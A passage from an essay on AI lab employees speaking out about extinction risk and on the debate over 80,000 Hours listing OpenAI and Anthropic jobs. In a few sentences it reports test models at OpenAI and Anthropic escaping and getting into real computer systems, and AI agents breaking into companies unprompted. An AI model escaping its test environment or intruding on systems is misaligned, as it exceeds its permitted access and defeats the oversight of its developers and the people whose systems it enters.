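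Two senior researchers who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon almost at once. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was right about what insiders believe. In the same reply, he put the risk of extinction within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, stressed that he was speaking only for himself. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried. Nolan adds that Marks blamed commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals for the companies' decision to keep building, and said that researchers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but can't reliably align them.

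If Coxon and Marks are both right, the people journalists most want to interview are among the most frightened and the most careful to hide it. This rests on two people's impressions, but they were well placed to form them.

### The post and the hacks

Coxon's post drew far more attention than two earlier resignations. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that it passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's complaint on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 reached about 1 million in two days. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) puts the count for Coxon's post at 159 million by 10 September, with another 41 million for Hubinger's reply. Views on X measure exposure and don't show how many people changed their minds.

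Coxon can't take all the credit, because events that summer had already prepared his audience. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* recounts that in July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, within about a week of each other, that models under test had escaped and got into real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their evaluations in response. These pauses and the July letter came before Coxon resigned, so his resignation didn't cause them. Senator Josh Hawley's investigation, which Newton also reports, was into the Hugging Face attack itself. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence is also doubtful evidence of his influence, because Newton says they announced it earlier that month.

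The timing of the sudden surge fits the post better than the hacks. News of the hacks had been public for weeks without a similar reaction, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within roughly two days of Coxon's announcement. The hacks and other events probably did much to make people ready to listen, and the post probably prompted them all to start talking that week. Nobody can cleanly separate the two effects, since Coxon and Marks both cited the hacks as evidence.

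There were other causes. OpenAI's leaders had published their own warnings days earlier. Lichtenberg notes that public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March, around the time of Sharma's resignation, and had hardened since. He also suggests that an availability cascade contributed, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can start almost by chance and can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence that he was right. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that calls for a slowdown from the companies' chief executives later drew still more attention.

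Hubinger's case counts against the view that silence was the main problem, because he had been giving similar warnings for years. In a 2022 talk, he guessed that a model that thought it could kill us would do so. Few people outside the field paid attention until a colleague resigned and the news had made the danger easier to imagine. An employee who speaks too early may achieve almost nothing at the time. But Hubinger's long record made it hard to dismiss his reply to Coxon as sudden panic, and someone who had stayed quiet until September 2026 wouldn't have had that advantage.

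Joe Benton drew a different lesson about what outsiders need. Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's post and was about to join the independent evaluator METR, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Benton thinks the technical means of limiting the pace of AI can be built, but that political will is missing, and so is legal cover, since companies that agreed to restrain themselves together could face antitrust claims. Benton doubts that the will can appear while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier, where a lab could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing.

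METR's role is to let outsiders check. The public can learn from employees' warnings that insiders are afraid, but Axios called the warnings from Coxon and his colleagues "impossible to validate or appraise". Benton wants companies to report near-misses and how fast their models are improving, and to let independent assessors test whether the companies meet minimum safety standards. This outside-game strategy depends less on how brave or credible any particular employee is.

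### Crying wolf

Some people who take the danger seriously think that warnings can come too soon. A writer on the EA Forum made this case in 2023, when leading scientists and politicians had begun to talk about extinction. The writer thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away. If so, people in 2028 would have seen the benefits of AI and some ordinary harms, and the warnings of 2023 would look silly. Politicians who had staked their reputations on those warnings would be embarrassed and would be harder to win back just as the real danger approached.

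Others replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so nobody would think the fuss had been about nothing. But impressive systems that seem harmless could, on the opposing view, make people less afraid. By 2026 that looked unlikely, because AI agents had broken into companies unprompted. The general worry is still sound. If Coxon's audience remembers only that AI was supposed to kill everyone by 2030, and it doesn't, the next warning will be harder to deliver. Hubinger's estimate of a little above 10% is safer in principle, because it implies that the disaster most likely won't happen, but the public may not take that into account.

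The objection also applies to demands. One researcher who signed a 2023 letter calling for an immediate pause in AI development later thought the call had been a bit premature. A pause probably can't last long, so it may be more useful once there is stronger evidence of misalignment and AI systems can help with the research. Asking too early could use up the political will needed for a later pause.

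This is a good reason to be careful about giving dates or demanding immediate action, but a much weaker reason to hide what one believes. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* called for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but gave no date and asked for no pause. The organisers wanted it to create common knowledge that many experts were concerned, and people can still cite it without embarrassment. Similarly, an employee can say that an agreement to stop would be better than the race without saying that governments must sign one this year.

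### Warnings that sound like advertising

Other outsiders hear the warnings and don't believe them. They suspect the warnings are marketing, because a technology powerful enough to end the world sounds worth buying. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) observes that talk of danger suggests only a few companies can build AI safely, which appeals to investors. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* argues that the warnings also help the industry politically. It notes that in September 2023 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning, praised American companies' voluntary rules moments later, and within months was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

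Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the fear is much older and more widespread than the companies' interest in it. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 10% or more. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Of the three scientists often called the godfathers of AI, Hinton and Bengio are alarmed and have no major AI company to promote, while Yann LeCun runs one and says he isn't worried.

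Alexander also thinks that a plot to frighten customers would be very stupid. The Axios report gives him some support. Only 26% of voters in an NBC News poll viewed AI positively, and several chief executives privately feared a movement to ban it. His evidence makes it hard to believe that the companies invented the fear, but it doesn't show that they never profit from it. AlgorithmWatch's complaint could be right even without a conspiracy, because a chief executive can sincerely fear extinction and still prefer discussing it to discussing a rule that would cost the company money next year.

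This suspicion gives employees a reason to speak more plainly. A vague statement that AI is very dangerous can sound like marketing, and Bagiński and Buteau's side of the argument warned that politicians may take it as a request for more funding. A request to stop every lab, including the speaker's own, is harder to read as advertising. It also helped that Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He did still own shares in OpenAI, which he had just accused of gambling with everyone's lives.

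## The dispute over 80,000 Hours and OpenAI jobs

People can play the inside game only if a company hires them, and the 80,000 Hours job board helps this happen. Its staff pick from publicly advertised vacancies, and its slogan describes the jobs as "handpicked" to help readers tackle the world's most pressing problems. 80,000 Hours normally spends less than a minute on a vacancy if it already knows the organisation and the type of role. It asks readers to treat a listing as a positive signal and the absence of one as neutral. A listing therefore gives a job some of the charity's reputation for helping people do good, and may persuade readers to apply who otherwise wouldn't.

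The argument over these listings has mostly been about whether safety-minded people should join the labs, and much less about what they should say publicly once they do.

### Jobs that weren't about safety

In May 2023 Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the AI labs, wrote privately to 80,000 Hours about its listings for jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some seemed to have little to do with safety. OpenAI was hiring an IT engineer to support its Macs and audiovisual equipment, and a software engineer to build and deploy products. Anthropic was hiring a product manager, and a "prompt engineer and librarian" to work out what was useful to customers. Ellen thought that sending talented people to these jobs would help the companies grow, and that the companies would use their safety work to attract other idealistic recruits and avoid stricter rules. Applicants might not realise this, because the job board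 described Anthropic as a safety and research company and gave no warning.

80,000 Hours removed one of the jobs. Nine months later Ellen published the complaint. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the original version of the charity's guide to working at AI companies, replied that working at a lab could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles". The guide's reason was career capital, meaning skills, contacts and credentials that are useful later. This differs from the inside game, because someone who fixes laptops at OpenAI to build a career isn't changing what OpenAI does, and may do all their good somewhere else. Ellen answered that these jobs might let some people gain skills and contacts, but that 80,000 Hours was directly helping the labs grow commercially by promoting the jobs.

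Ellen also doubted that applicants read the guide before applying. 80,000 Hours had added links to it in the companies' descriptions in June 2023, but staff had accidentally deleted them a few weeks before Ellen's post. They hadn't noticed the deletion, and they then restored the links.

One reader defended even a largely ceremonial safety job, partly because its holder could blow the whistle or leave a paper trail of concerns. Ellen accepted that safety staff might do more good than harm if some of them blew the whistle, but saw little sign of it. On this view, joining might be worthwhile, but only for people who will speak out.

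### The case for removing OpenAI

In July 2024 a LessWrong writer who posts as Raemon asked 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board altogether. Raemon thought that some people might do useful work at OpenAI, but that they would need to understand the company well and hold on to their own judgement under pressure, and that a public job board doesn't select for either. Raemon also disliked the Anthropic listings, but thought the case against them was less clear.

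The post gave four main grounds:

- OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it then had to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. According to Raemon, it provided nowhere near that much, and it dissolved the team when Jan Leike, one of its leaders, left.
- It had made departing staff sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret.
- Helen Toner, a former board member, said that chief executive Sam Altman had misled the board. By Toner's account, the board learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, Altman didn't disclose that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and he repeatedly gave inaccurate information about safety processes. Toner also said that he lied to other directors to try to push her out.
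- Several former employees, including Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, had said that OpenAI's safety culture wasn't on course to handle AI as capable as humans.

The evidence for these claims varies. 80,000 Hours reports the agreements as fact in its guide, but says only that the superalignment team "reportedly" didn't get its computing power. Toner's account comes from one side of the bitter fight in which the board dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Raemon had also accused OpenAI of going back on its policy against military use, but withdrew the accusation after another participant pointed out that changing a rule for customers isn't breaking a promise.

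Raemon wanted OpenAI to have a way to regain good standing, but didn't think an apology or a new safety team would be enough, because a company could offer either just to look good. Raemon would give more weight to Altman's departure, or to senior leaders admitting what had gone wrong, holding Altman accountable and saying what evidence would make them change their plans for building larger models.

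### Silence by contract

Until May 2024, employees leaving OpenAI risked losing their equity unless they agreed not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. OpenAI ended the practice after a public outcry.

Because of these agreements, outsiders could infer almost nothing from former employees' silence. Suppose that, without a contract, 90% of contented leavers and 45% of alarmed ones would say nothing in public (these numbers are invented). Silence then doubles the odds that a particular leaver was contented. If a contract keeps nearly everyone in both groups quiet, silence leaves the odds unchanged, but outsiders who don't know about the contract will still find it reassuring. Raemon guessed that most of the safety staff in an earlier wave of departures had been under such agreements, so the lack of criticism from most of them was little evidence that they were contented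 with OpenAI.

Friendly contact with current staff could mislead people too. In a discussion of *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, a safety-focused academic recalls coming to trust OpenAI more after writing a report with its researchers, who had individually backed whistleblowing and independent oversight. The researchers did not know that OpenAI's leaders were writing clauses into their contracts that would take away their equity if they criticised the company on leaving. The researchers' sincere views were therefore poor evidence about their employer.

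An employee who stays quiet as a strategy, by contrast, is protecting their own influence and can decide to speak when it matters more. Someone who has left has little inside influence to protect, so the inside-game argument gives them hardly any reason to stay quiet, and the contract mainly benefits the company. But an employee might stay quiet for years, planning to speak on the way out, and then discover that speaking costs them a large part of their wealth. Anyone who plans to speak later should find out what they will have to sign. 80,000 Hours warns that a lab could still find ways to put pressure on people after they leave.

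### Endorsing the job but not the company

The manager of the job board replied publicly to Raemon, agreeing that OpenAI had been manipulative. The manager had lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritise safety, but didn't consider a listing an endorsement. Since the news about OpenAI a month earlier, the board had cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, a small share of the jobs the company advertised. Each lab's entry linked to the guide.

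The argument for the security jobs was that even a reckless company wants to keep its models from leaking to competitors, and the world is safer if it succeeds. Raemon weakly disagreed but thought the position was reasonable. The manager also thought the safety jobs were worth doing even if the people in them had little political power and came second to staff making models more capable. So the case for these listings didn't depend on employees influencing the company's decisions, let alone on their staying quiet to protect that influence.

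Many readers thought that listing a company's jobs on the board endorsed the company, even if unintentionally. One participant proposed splitting the board into two sections, one for organisations that 80,000 Hours endorsed and another for individual jobs that might do good anyway. This participant expected at least 10% of visitors to see a listing as some kind of endorsement, and would have thought better of the existing board if a survey had found fewer. Nobody in the discussion had survey data on this. But it's hard to see how a board of jobs described as handpicked could avoid giving this impression, and the manager accepted that it might be a problem.

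The same participant worried that if 80,000 Hours bluntly told applicants to treat a company as a hostile place, the company might become hostile to 80,000 Hours and to anyone who had followed its advice. This is close to the inside game's second premise, applied to an adviser instead of an employee. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought that an adviser should give its honest opinion and put up with any retaliation. He compared 80,000 Hours to a rating agency, which is useless if it can't give bad ratings, and recalled how many people had been hurt after trusting what effective altruists said about Sam Bankman-Fried and his fraudulent cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Habryka's view seems right for a job board, which has little access to lose because it lists vacancies that companies have already advertised to everyone.

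The old OpenAI card had mentioned only that the company was the subject of "news stories relating to their safety work". One reader thought this wording was far too favorable if it referred to the safety staff who had left. The manager admitted neglecting the wording and changed it during the discussion. Raemon called the new version an improvement but still pretty insufficient, and suggested telling applicants to judge for themselves whether each job did more good than harm. Another reader couldn't find the disclaimer.

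### Is an alignment job a safety job?

Raemon also asked how 80,000 Hours would know if OpenAI called work "alignment" when it did nothing for safety. Raemon's example was a research job on OpenAI's Alignment Science team. The duties included writing fast code for training models, running experiments and finding ways to use language models in alignment research. Raemon thought there was a 60% chance that this was mostly capabilities work.

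The manager preferred to judge the team as a whole. OpenAI said the team was developing ways to make AI systems follow human intent even once people could no longer supervise them directly. The manager didn't expect that description to be a straightforward lie, and said 80,000 Hours already left some OpenAI jobs off the board because it wasn't confident they were really about safety. The manager would be more inclined to drop a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year or changed its stated goal to put less emphasis on safety.

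Raemon thought this trusted OpenAI too much, given its record on the 20% promise. The work could also be useless without anyone lying. An outsider would have trouble telling whether a team was learning things that will help with superhuman AI, wrongly believed that it was, or was using the word "alignment" mainly for publicity.

The manager deserves credit for naming evidence that would change the listing, which people rarely do in such arguments. But the test is slow, and it would miss the failure that started the dispute, because a team can publish good papers and keep an admirable goal while the company denies it the computing power it needs. The team's members would know this, which is one reason their silence matters to an adviser trying to judge the job from outside.

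In another thread, one critic doubted that OpenAI would openly move a committed safety researcher onto capabilities work. The critic thought it could instead keep proposing borderline projects, which a junior engineer can refuse only so many times. Over time, the researcher might start asking whether a project could ever help with safety instead of how much it was likely to help.

### Would someone worse take the job?

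A common defence of the listings is that the labs will fill these jobs anyway, so it is better if someone careful gets them. Let Y be the good that a careful applicant would do in the job, R the good that the replacement would do, and f the chance that the company would otherwise have filled it. The difference the applicant makes by taking the job is

*Y − f × R*.

Suppose the job is harmful, but less so if a careful person does it, so that Y is −1 and R is −4 (again, invented numbers). Taking it then helps if f is above 1/4. If the applicant could do 2 units of good outside the labs, the lab job is the better choice only if f is above 3/4.

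80,000 Hours rejects this as a reason to do harmful work. It points out that the company's first choice would probably do the work better, so Y could be worse than R. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the labs are short of talented people, so f may be well below 1. Even if the harm would happen anyway, common-sense morality gives people a strong reason not to be the one who does it. In a separate discussion, the manager said the board wouldn't list a job it considered harmful in the hope that a reader would do less damage than someone else, because proposing that to a stranger was too morally fraught. It also wouldn't list a job that someone would have to do badly to do good.

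For real safety jobs, the argument instead weakens the case for applying. If the replacement would also do some good, R is positive, and the careful applicant adds less than it first appears. A security engineer who has never thought about extinction can still stop a foreign government from stealing a model. To make a difference, the applicant has to do something the replacement wouldn't, such as choosing better research problems or refusing to approve a dangerous release. Speaking publicly could be another example, so an employee who has ruled it out has fewer ways to add value.

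Another objection was to the listing itself. One critic argued that OpenAI is so well known that anyone who needs 80,000 Hours to tell them about its jobs is unlikely to do important safety work there. On this view, the listing mostly persuades people who already know about OpenAI but are hesitating, because it makes the job look approved. Disclaimers could make this worse, since readers may assume that a job must be very good for 80,000 Hours to list it despite the warnings.

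This is convincing for alignment researchers, who mostly know the labs already, but weaker for people in other fields. An experienced security engineer at a bank has heard of OpenAI but may never have considered that protecting its models could reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The board is probably most useful for recruiting people like this, and Raemon objected least to security jobs. If nobody needed the board to find these jobs, removing them would do little harm, but keeping them would also send few people to OpenAI. The remaining harm would come from how the listings affect readers' view of the company.

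### What 80,000 Hours advises now

80,000 Hours has become much more wary of jobs at AI companies since June 2023, when its guide *Should you work at a leading AI lab* listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance as an advantage and said that "many" roles had high potential to reduce risk. It decided to rewrite the guide in May 2024 because events over the previous year had made it more concerned about the companies. The new summary says "some" roles and no longer lists shaping governance as an advantage. The guide's overall recommendation is "it's complicated". It tells readers to avoid most non-safety jobs unless they trust a company's leaders enough to feel "awesome" about helping it succeed, whereas Hilton had defended such jobs a few months earlier. The guide's last substantial update was in August 2024.

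The job cards are more recent and blunter. By March 2026, 80,000 Hours listed 30 safety, policy and security jobs on its *OpenAI* card, but said there that it had concerns about the company's record and did "not recommend almost any roles" at OpenAI. It listed these jobs because it thought OpenAI might build human-level AI within a decade, in which case safety and security work there could be extremely important. It invited anyone who received an offer to ask for career advice.

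In November 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Anthropic* card listed 38 such jobs and carried a harsher warning. In it, 80,000 Hours accused frontier companies in general of "gambling with our future" by speeding towards AI that improves itself. It advised readers to take a safety job at one only if they could confidently argue that it would do more for safety than their other options, and had tested that argument on other people. This advice partly addresses Raemon's worry about sending people in unprepared, though 80,000 Hours can't make anyone follow it.

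The warnings may not reach everyone who sees the jobs. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board takes most of its listings from 80,000 Hours and another careers service, Probably Good. In August 2026 it carried an OpenAI job on the safety of self-improving AI, labelled "direct high impact on an important cause".

80,000 Hours has encouraged some people to work inside AI companies, but it doesn't appear to have ever advised them to keep quiet in public. Its guide suggests that employees who see something seriously harmful consider internal complaints, whistleblowing or resignation, though it warns that these often achieve nothing and can backfire. It also tells employees to pick their battles and spend almost all their working time doing their job well, because criticism is more powerful when it comes from a high performer. Arguing badly, it adds, could convince colleagues that the case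 for caution is weak. This advice is about how to be persuasive at work, and someone could follow all of it while telling the public exactly how worried they are.

The charity's 2026 advice leans further towards speaking out. 80,000 Hours tells lab employees that they have rare influence which "may disappear soon", so saving it for later is risky. Its examples of people who used that influence well include the OpenAI staff who raised concerns in public and Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of where the race could lead. That autumn, 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* listed, among other policy ideas, hearings where company staff would have to answer questions under oath, including about safety results too embarrassing to publish.
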